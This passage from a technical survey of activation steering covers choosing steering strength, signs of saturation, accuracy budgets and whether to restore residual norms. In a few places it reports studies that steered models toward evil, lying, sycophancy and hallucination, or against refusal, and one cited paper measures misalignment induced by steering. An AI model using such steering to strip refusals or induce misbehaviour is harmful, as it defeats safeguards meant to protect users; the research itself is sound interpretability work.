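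The plots of next-token probabilities show the eight tokens that were most likely at a multiplier of 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. Because the tokens were chosen by their probability at such a large strength, the plots leave out tokens that ended up rare. They are therefore better evidence of how a concept's tokens compete with each other than of how the rest of the vocabulary behaves.

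They measured the concept's presence by sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asking Gemma 3 12B whether the concept appeared. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and results were less clean for lying than for joy. For some layers and strengths, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

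The concept presence curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of this false peak. The original prompt accepted any related word, even in incoherent text, so a saturated model that only lists words about evil could score highly. An operator therefore can't use concept presence alone to decide when to stop increasing the coefficient.

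On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and flat at large strengths. Accuracy on the MMLU exam also fell as the coefficient on the evil steering vector increased.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar pattern with a different measurement. For each prompt, they took two matched answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They measured preference as the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities and utility as the log-odds of their combined probability. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference first changed linearly with the steering factor, then leveled off. Utility peaked near a steering factor of zero, then declined and leveled off.

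The straight part of the curve matches the simple theory, in which the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exactly linear in α. Normalization would explain the leveling off. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that strong steering pushes activations out of the region the model learned to process in training, so later layers decode them unreliably. Their formulas fit the curves closely, but normalization would produce a similar shape, so the fit doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. Both may contribute, since turning the residual stream far from its usual direction is one way to leave that region.

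Editing the weights of some layers, or training a small add-on to them, produced the same curves. These methods also add a change to the activations that grows with the steering factor, so the same normalization argument should apply.

### A search with an upper limit

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step search. The first step finds α*, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, for example by putting most of the probability on a few tokens or producing output that no longer depends on the prompt. The second step searches between 0 and α* for the strength that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping quality above a set limit. They give no numerical threshold for prompt dependence.

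1. Fix the layer and the positions to steer, and state the strength as a fraction of the median residual norm there.
2. Choose 20 or more unrelated prompts and run them without steering, then at strengths that double each time, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 12.8.
3. At each strength, record the next-token probabilities p_i(z) for every prompt i at a steered position, and average them over prompts to get p̄(z).
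4. Calculate the prompt dependence D, which is the average over prompts of Σ p_i(z)·ln(p_i(z)/p̄(z)), summed over all tokens z.
5. Set α* at the largest strength where D is still at least half its unsteered value and the generated text is readable.
6. Test a finer grid below α*, discard every strength that fails the quality limit, and keep the one with the best concept score.
7. Confirm that choice on prompts that played no part in the search.

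D is zero when every prompt gives the same probabilities. For example, if two prompts give the tokens of a two-token vocabulary probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), D is 0.37. If steering changes the probabilities to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), D falls to 0.005, so the next token no longer carries much information about the prompt. The threshold of one half is a convention, and an operator may need a stricter one. If steering covers only the prompt, D can stay high at the generated positions while the text gets worse, so the operator has to rely more on the quality limit.

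Published searches differ mainly in how they limit the loss of quality. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions per setting. It chose the setting that expressed the trait most strongly with an average coherence of at least 75, then tested coefficients within 0.5 of the chosen one in steps of 0.1. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) instead required the steered model to keep at least 80% of its unsteered score for general ability. A relative limit like this is easier to apply to different models because their unsteered scores may differ.

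Five questions are very few for choosing between coefficients 0.1 apart. If coherence varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five answers has a standard error of 6.7 points, which could easily hide a small difference between neighboring coefficients. Using the same questions at every strength removes some of this noise, but chance may still determine which coefficient is chosen.

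The strongest settings may fail any sensible quality limit. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered text between descriptions of calm and stormy weather, testing eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, where coherence also got worse. The paper kept eight of the 224 settings and selected from them at each step of the text instead of using one throughout.

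The upper limit also changes with the layer, even when the unit accounts for the norm. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered features in two models with a fixed grid of coefficients, each scaled by the layer's activation norm. In the 2-billion-parameter model, coherence collapsed at layer 24. The norm there was about 188, compared with about 75 at layer 22, and the paper attributes the collapse to the resulting 2.5-fold increase in force. But if the grid multiplied the norm, the relative strength was the same at both layers, and something else, such as having fewer layers left before the output, would have made it more harmful at layer 24. In the 9-billion-parameter model, most features at layer 36 needed coefficients larger than any in the grid.

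Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that each prompt has its own geometry around the steering direction, so two vectors equally well aligned with a concept can produce different results. In their theory, an operator can estimate the size of the part of the vector perpendicular to the ideal direction, but not whether that part will help or hinder the concept. Average quality over many prompts can hide the ones that fail, but also reporting the share of answers below the limit makes these failures visible.

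### Signs of too little, too much and saturation

No single measurement separates all the regimes, because the target behavior can look the same when steering has no effect and when it has broken the model. The table combines measures of behavior, text and prompt dependence.

| Regime | Target behavior | Generated text | Next-token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too little | close to unsteered | normal | close to unsteered for each prompt |
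| Usable | clearly changed | fluent and on task | changed, but still different between prompts |
| Too much | strong, or falling again | repetition, stray languages, ignored instructions, answers that never end | less different between prompts |
| Saturated | flat as α increases | one token or a short list of words | nearly identical for all prompts |

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows why measuring only the behavior can mislead. It steered layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B and scored the coherence of answers to 313 prompts. Only 63 answers (20.13%) passed the coherence threshold at a strength of 3, and only four (1.28%) passed at 5. Some outputs consisted of repeated markers or almost no text. The misalignment measure was low under weak steering, when the model had barely changed, and low again under strong steering, when its answers were nonsense. Because vectors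 were added at 16 layers, the coefficient greatly understates the total strength.

Some signs of damage are easy to measure automatically. *Selective Steering* (2026) counts repeated word sequences, checks whether the output stays in one language and measures how well the text compresses, since repetitive text compresses easily. One angular steering method, which rotates the residual stream toward a direction, produced a repetition score of 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. It also lowered the language-consistency score, where 1 is perfect, to 0.76 in Qwen2.5-3B. Perplexity is less reliable at extreme strengths, because text that repeats a single word can be very predictable and so have low perplexity.

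### Capability budgets

A quality limit based on coherence may miss losses of knowledge or reasoning, so Raj set explicit limits on how much steering could reduce accuracy. Raj tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. After fixing the layer by its effect on the behavior, Raj chose one coefficient in each direction, which gives 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases for each accuracy limit.

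The search chose the coefficient that changed behavior the most while keeping accuracy within a set budget on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The budget required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark to stay above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points. If no coefficient met the budget, the search returned zero, which left the model unsteered. Raj then fixed the choices and repeated the behavior tests and benchmarks on new questions. A setting passed if behavior still changed in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stayed within budget.

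| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived new questions | Share of nonzero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The effects on behavior carried over well to new questions. Across all 109 distinct nonzero settings, the rank correlation between the behavioral effects in the search and on new questions was 0.945. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior on new questions, but only nine met the accuracy limits. The models differed more in how well they maintained accuracy. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings met the limits, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, the number that met them ranged from 8 of 14 in Mistral to 12 of 14 in Qwen2.5.

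Some of the failures at 1 point probably occur because the tests are small, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes the correctness of 5% of answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured loss, so even a measured loss of zero would fail the 1-point budget. Each setting has to pass three such tests, so many harmless interventions would fail.

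Selection also causes failures. The search takes the coefficient with the strongest effect among those that pass, so it tends to choose coefficients close to the limit, some of which passed by luck. A larger budget allows stronger coefficients, whose real losses may again be close to the limit. This could explain why survival barely improved when the budget rose from 3 points to 5. An operator who must stay within 3 points could search with a budget of 2, leaving a 1-point margin for this error.

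### Losses outside the budget

The settings Raj chose at the 3-point budget protected three benchmarks but hurt average performance on two tasks not used in the search. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. The math test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

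Raj's appendix lists the relative strength of each chosen setting beside its raw coefficient and compares these strengths with the losses in performance. Across all 56 cases, relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.819 with the rise in prediction error on WikiText-2, where 1 would mean that stronger interventions always did more damage. Within single models, this correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1. The overall correlation with the loss in math accuracy was 0.57. Relative strength is therefore a useful but far from complete warning of general damage. Because these strengths are fractions of the layer's mean residual norm, any massive activations in the calibration data would make them look too small.

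Free-form answers exposed further problems. Another language model scored them from 0 to 4 for how much of the target behavior they showed.

| Behavior | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering toward hallucination and away from it gave about the same score, both higher than the unsteered score. Llama 3.1 also failed to end its answer within 4,096 tokens for 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered against refusal, and for 5 of 24 when steering toward hallucination. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this failure because the model only has to choose an answer. A search for the largest usable strength should therefore include long answers in the format the model will produce in use.

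### Random vectors of equal length

A large vector may change a model's behavior simply by disturbing the model. To check this, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct settings with 20 random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer with the same coefficient. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random vectors shifted it by about 0.001. In 105 of the 109 settings, the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors' effects. Because each setting had only 20 random vectors, Raj treats that percentile as descriptive, not as a significance test.

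Two stricter controls gave similar averages. The first built vectors from the same examples but randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as positive, which made the labels meaningless. The real vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these in only 72.5% of settings, so the examples may produce some of the effect even without correct labels. The second control rescaled random vectors until they disturbed next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. This addresses the objection that random vectors of the same length are less disruptive.

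These comparisons show that the direction matters for the behavior, but they measured only the target behavior, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from length alone. An operator can find out by also running the quality tests with the random vectors. If random vectors of the same length reduce accuracy as much as the steering vector does, a better direction is unlikely to help unless it works at a lower strength. If they reduce it much less, the steering vector's direction is interfering with the task, and building the vector from different examples may raise the usable limit.

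## Deciding whether to restore the original norm

Adding a steering vector changes the residual stream's direction and usually increases its norm. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal norm, for example, increases the norm by 41%. The operator can keep the larger norm, scale the state back to its original norm, or rotate the state toward the steering direction without changing its norm. This choice matters even though the next sublayer's input is normalized, because the sublayer adds its output to the unnormalized state.

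### The operations and where they coincide

Renormalized addition adds the vector and then restores the norm r that the stream had before:

h ← r(h + αv)/‖h + αv‖ = (h + αv)/k

where k = √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²), as before. The direction is the same as after plain addition, so the formulas for the turn and the new concept score still hold.

Rotation sets the direction first. Let q be the vector of length 1 along the part of h that is perpendicular to v, so q = (û − cv)/√(1 − c²). Rotating the stream to a target concept score γ gives

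h ← r(γv + √(1 − γ²)·q)

A norm factor β then lets the operator choose the length separately from the angle:

h ← βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)·q)

Aparin and Gaintseva compare these operations with three others in one framework.

| Operation | What the operator fixes | Norm afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain addition | the coefficient α | kr |
| Renormalized addition | the coefficient α | r |
| Matched addition | the concept score γ, with a separate α for each token | r√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) |
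| Rotation to a target | the concept score γ | r |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | the number of degrees turned | r |
| Rotation with a norm factor | the concept score γ and the factor β | βr |

All six keep the stream in the plane that contains h and v, so several differ only in the length of the result. Plain and renormalized addition give the same direction, as do matched addition and rotation to a target. Matched addition is that rotation scaled by √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)), so renormalizing it gives exactly the rotation.

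In the running example, adding αv with α = 5 to h = (7, −1, 5, 5) gives (7, −1, 8.54, 1.46), which has norm 11.18. Rescaling this vector to the original norm of 10 gives (6.26, −0.89, 7.63, 1.31). Rotating h to a concept score of 0.447 gives the same vector.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) instead rotates the stream towards v by a fraction t of the angle θ between h and v, with t between 0 and 1. The final concept score is cos((1 − t)θ). For a perpendicular stream, t = 0.5 gives a score of 0.71, and t = 1 gives a score of 1 and discards everything the stream contained before. Rotation can therefore reach full saturation at an ordinary-looking setting, while addition only approaches it as the coefficient grows.

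### Why the length still matters

Let S be the steered stream and F the output of the next sublayer. Multiplying S by β doesn't change F, because the sublayer receives the same normalized input. After the addition, the stream is

βS + F = β(S + F/β)

The next normalization removes the outer β, so the second sublayer receives the same input as if the stream had kept its length and the first sublayer's output had been divided by β. The same argument applies to every sublayer up to the final normalization. Multiplying the steered stream by β is therefore equivalent to dividing the outputs of all later sublayers at that position by β.

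This result is derived from scale invariance, not from experiments. It is exact for pre-norm and sandwich-norm models, apart from the tiny constant in the normalization. It also holds when each token has its own β, because attention uses normalized copies of the other tokens' streams.

With β = 1.2, every later output has 1/1.2 = 83% of its usual weight. A perpendicular output 0.3 times as long as the original stream would turn the state by 14.0° instead of 16.7°. With β = 0.9, later outputs have 11% more weight than usual.

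Restoring the norm after an addition has the opposite effect of letting the norm grow. The next table compares matched addition with rotation to the same score, for a residual stream that starts perpendicular to v.

| Target concept score | Added length ρ | Norm factor if left alone | Weight of later outputs, compared with a restored norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0.5% less |
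| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 5% less |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 13% less |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 29% less |

Whether you restore the original norm makes little difference for weak steering, but at a score of 0.7 it changes the weight of every later sublayer by more than a quarter.

The size of the effect also depends on the layer being steered. If the vector is added after the last sublayer, only the final normalization remains, so the choice has no effect. At earlier layers, β changes the relative weight of more sublayer outputs. Increasing the norm can't help indefinitely, because a very large β would make the later sublayers' outputs negligible, and the model would in effect predict the next token directly from the steered state.

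Aparin and Gaintseva propose a different explanation for why a larger norm helps. They suggest that the norm partly determines how much information a token's state can hold. Strong steering at a fixed norm would then use much of that capacity for the concept and leave too little for the context, while a larger norm would increase the capacity.

However, a larger norm can't give the next sublayer more room. If the stream was perpendicular to the steering direction before steering, then at a concept score of 0.7 its earlier content reaches that sublayer at 71% of its former size for any β. The larger norm does protect that content and the steering direction from being diluted by later outputs. If "capacity" means this protection, the two explanations largely agree.

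The derivation doesn't show why giving later outputs less weight should improve predictions. Strong steering may give later sublayers unusual inputs that cause them to write poor outputs, and these would do less harm when the residual stream has a larger norm. None of the experiments described below tested this.

### The case for preserving the norm

Norm-preserving edits predate the recent interest in rotation. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects undesirable activations across a plane that separates them from desirable ones, then adjusts the result to reach the desired angle. A reflection preserves a vector's length, and the paper uses it instead of a full rotation because it requires less computation.

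Vu and Nguyen base their argument for angular steering on RMSNorm, which discards length. They conclude that direction matters more than magnitude. They also argue that rotation is easier to tune than a raw coefficient, which depends on the residual norm.

The argument about tuning is sound, but setting the steering strength as a fraction of the norm solves the same problem without a rotation. The argument from RMSNorm doesn't justify restoring the norm, because if length had no effect, restoring it would make no difference. Restoring it matters because later layers' outputs keep their usual size while the residual stream grows.

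Angular steering also differs from the rotations above because it uses a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the feature direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which candidate directions vary across layers. The method finds the part of the activation that lies in this plane, rotates only that part to a chosen angle θ and leaves the rest alone:

h ← h − proj(h) + ‖proj(h)‖·(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

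Here proj(h) is the part of h in the plane. The formula preserves the norm but limits the strength of the intervention. If h has norm 10 and proj(h) has norm 3, no rotation angle can raise the concept score above 0.3. Rotating all of h toward v does not have this limit.

Vu and Nguyen also apply their rotation after the normalization before each attention and MLP sublayer. The rotation edits the sublayer's input but not the residual stream, so it doesn't change how much weight the sublayer's output has in the stream. Their results therefore give little evidence on whether someone who steers the stream itself should restore the norm.

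In tests at 10-degree steps around the circle, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters produced coherent text at every angle. Both 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent over a wide arc, even though the rotation preserved the norm. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point toward the feature, kept perplexity closer to the unsteered level. Limiting which tokens were steered helped in a case where preserving the norm was not enough.

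You et al. give the most direct argument for preserving the norm of the residual stream. They measured activation norms at the last token of true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the mean norms differed by less than 1% at all 32 layers. They infer that truthfulness lies in the activation's direction and that steering should preserve its norm.

The measurement supports the first half of this inference better than the second. If the norm carries no information about truthfulness, changing it doesn't destroy any. The change could still damage the model in other ways, but comparing norms can't detect that.

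Their method rotates each generated token's state toward the truthful direction. A gate increases the rotation the more a state leans toward the opposite direction, and sets it to zero if the state already leans toward the truthful one. The table shows their main results on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice score averages three measures, and the open-ended score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

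| Model and method | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama, plain addition | 40.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama, gated rotation | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unsteered | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, plain addition | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen, gated rotation | 51.6 | 77.8 |

These are large gains over addition, and gated rotation also scored highest on the five other multiple-choice benchmarks tested with Llama. But unlike plain addition, gated rotation restores the norm, chooses a separate angle for each token and leaves some tokens unsteered, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributes. An ungated version also beat the addition baselines on Qwen, which suggests that the gate isn't responsible for the whole gain, but that version still chooses a separate angle for each token.

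Preserving the norm didn't prevent damage at high strengths. In a sweep on Llama-3.1-8B, the open-ended score rose from 36.2 without steering to 54.3 at a strength of 0.5, then fell to 11.4 at a strength of 1, where 96.9% of answers were truthful but only 11.7% were informative. The first multiple-choice measure kept improving, from 27.1 to 46.2, so choosing the strength by that measure alone would have selected the one with the worst open-ended score.

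You et al. also measured effective rank, which describes how many directions a set of activations spreads over. Strong steering reduces it because all the activations move toward the same direction. When rotation and addition had each lowered it by about 50, rotation gave 8% to 10% higher multiple-choice accuracy. The comparison matches the methods on this one measure of damage but not on angle, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

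Two other experiments reported benefits from methods that preserve the norm. In one, *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) rotated image tokens in four vision-language models to reduce racial and gender bias. Their method had the lowest average bias of any tested on all four models, and the difference was significant on three. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered model. They report that distortion from ordinary subtraction matters more in larger models. They applied the rotation where the image enters the language model, so the result may not hold for text tokens at a middle layer.

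The second experiment, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), steers randomly chosen tokens and rescales each one to its original norm. It also limits how far the state can move along the steering direction and penalizes repeated words during decoding. Using all three measures together gave a consistent improvement, but this doesn't show that rescaling caused it. *Selective Steering* likewise calls norm preservation essential and argues that the practical formula for angular steering violates it. However, the formula above preserves the norm exactly when its two axes are perpendicular and have length 1.

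### Separating the angle from the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their experiments to vary the angle and the norm separately. They used the same seven models as in their norm measurements and steered each at 75% of its depth. The concepts were truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and movie review sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). For each concept, they computed a steering direction as the difference between the mean activations on positive and negative examples, using 256 pairs. All the steering methods used the same direction, so differences in their results came from how they moved the state.

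They first tested where the concept information lies by training linear probes on the raw activation, on the activation rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the raw and rescaled probes never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for sentiment in SST-2 reached 92.5% accuracy on raw activations, 92.4% on rescaled ones and 53.4% on the norm alone. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

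In the Llama and Qwen models, norms vary so little at the last prompt token that rescaling was unlikely to remove much. Gemma-2-9B-it is a better test because its norms vary widely, and the result held there too, although all its probes were weaker. A linear probe on the norm alone can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a pattern in which a concept makes the norm either unusually large or unusually small. The results are still good evidence that these concepts are encoded mostly in direction.

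Next, they compared rotation to a target with matched addition at concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The two methods give each token the same direction and differ only in the norm. They measured the intended effect on each dataset, perplexity on 200 WikiText passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. At low scores, the two methods were close on all measures. At high scores, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy, while the intended effect was similar on average. Strictly preserving the norm therefore did more damage under strong steering.

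The last experiment varied β directly while holding the concept score fixed. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and its last two columns show the change in the concept task in percentage points.

| Concept score | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
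| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a concept score of 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The larger norm gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test cases at that score, and in 62 of 70 at a score of 0.5. Task scores varied much less with β, by at most 2.49 points (between 0.9 and 1.2 at a concept score of 0.7). Perplexity rose more than average in the 70-billion-parameter model, to 453 times the unsteered value at β = 1.0 and 282 times at β = 1.2.

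The factor of 1.8 has limited practical use because a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity can barely predict ordinary text. The intended effect was also smaller at 0.7 than at 0.3 or 0.5, so an operator had no reason to steer that hard. At 0.3, steering achieved most of the available gain, perplexity was about 1.7 times the unsteered value, and the choice of β hardly mattered. The benefit at 0.5 is more relevant, since perplexity fell by 22% and the task score rose slightly. Even there, reducing the concept score to 0.3 would have lowered perplexity far more than any tested value of β did.

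The results also fit the derivation. At a score of 0.1, where steering does little, β = 1.2 slightly raised perplexity, as expected from reducing the influence of later sublayers that were working normally. Under strong steering, reducing their influence helped. The best value at high strength was 1.2, the largest tested, so the optimum may be larger. For a stream that starts perpendicular to v, matched addition at a score of 0.7 corresponds to β = 1.4.

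The angle to v and the norm don't fully describe a steered state. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed and turned the rest of the state away from its original direction. A turn of 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by 22% to 23%. Turning toward directions along which activations normally vary a lot did more damage than turning toward random ones. All the operations in the first table leave q unchanged, so they avoid this kind of damage at the steered layer.

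### Why renormalizing a fixed addition changed so little

Another of their comparisons seems to contradict the matched-angle results. They calibrated plain and renormalized addition to reach the same target average concept scores, with one coefficient for all tokens. The two methods had similar task scores and perplexity at every target. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) are more negative in a blog post, saying that renormalization worsens generation quality, but neither account finds that it helps.

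The paper attributes the similarity to both methods producing the same direction. This can't be the full explanation, because matched addition and rotation also produce the same direction, yet they behaved very differently at high strength. The size of the norm change doesn't explain it either, because for a perpendicular stream, a concept score of 0.7 means a norm 1.4 times as large whether the coefficient was fixed or matched.

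The two pairs of methods differ in how they treat unusual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the norms of generated tokens vary by only 12.5%. If a fixed coefficient gives an average token a score of 0.7, tokens within one standard deviation of the mean norm score between about 0.66 and 0.75, assuming that all start perpendicular to v. Forcing each of these tokens to exactly 0.7 would change little. But the same coefficient turns a first token with 14 times the usual norm by only about 4°, while rotation to a target turns it by 44°.

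Later tokens rely on that first token as an attention sink. If the perplexity test steered every position, including the first, per-token targeting would have disturbed the sink, while fixed addition would have left it nearly intact. With the sink disturbed, later sublayers would write worse outputs at every position, and a larger residual norm should help most in that case because it reduces the weight of those outputs. With fixed addition, the outputs would be closer to normal, so their exact weight would matter less.

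Results for rotation by a fixed angle also fit this explanation. This method, too, turns the first token as far as the others, and at high strengths it had much higher perplexity than renormalized addition, although both preserve the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute that gap to how concept scores are distributed across tokens, which is compatible with the first token having a special role. But their data don't isolate the first token's effect, and fixed and matched coefficients also differ at ordinary tokens when those tokens start with different concept scores. In Gemma, uneven norms add to the difference.

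Repeating the matched-angle comparison without steering the massive tokens would test the idea. If rotation and matched addition then gave similar perplexity, disturbed sinks would probably be why the norm mattered so much. If the gap remained, the cause would have to be in the ordinary tokens.

### When each option is preferable

Aparin and Gaintseva note that they steered at one depth, covered few model families and concepts, used one way of finding directions and tried only four values of β, which limits how far their results apply. They give no rule for choosing β in a new model. Depth matters especially because β changes the weight of every later sublayer. In a 32-layer model, steering at layer 24 leaves eight later blocks and steering at layer 8 leaves 24, so the best β for one layer may be a poor choice for the other.

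For weak or moderate steering, up to a concept score of about 0.3, plain addition is enough. If the residual stream starts perpendicular to v, its norm grows by about 5% or less, and the measured differences between norm factors were tiny. Renormalizing does no obvious harm at this strength but has no demonstrated benefit.

When tokens have very different norms or already contain different amounts of the concept, steering to a target concept score is more consistent than using a fixed coefficient. Matched addition is a better default than rotation because the two are nearly the same at low scores and matched addition was more stable at high ones. As with any per-token scaling, the operator should skip tokens with massive activations. A gate like the one in You et al. can also skip tokens that don't need steering.

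β is worth tuning if a search for the largest usable strength ends at a concept score near 0.5. An operator could hold the score fixed and test β values from 0.9 to 1.4, using the same quality limits and unseen prompts as in that search. If perplexity is many times its normal level, the operator should lower the concept score first.

Restoring the norm makes more sense when steering at many layers, because the lengthening accumulates. In the earlier example of ten vectors in the same direction, the total share was 0.83, which makes a stream perpendicular to them 30% longer and gives later outputs 23% less weight. Restoring the norm after each addition prevents this, but it also shrinks the earlier content each time. You et al. found that rotating at two or three layers instead of one raised the open-ended score in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 52.2 to about 74, and that four or five layers did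 worse than three. They varied the number of layers but not the treatment of the norm, so the advantage of restoring it when steering at many layers is still a prediction.

Subtracting a direction can instead shorten the stream. In the earlier example with c = 0.3, removing the whole component along v left 95% of the norm, which gives later outputs about 5% more weight. That change is usually too small to justify a correction. At c = 0.7, the norm would fall to 71% and later outputs would have 40% more weight, so restoring the norm or comparing several values of β would be worthwhile.
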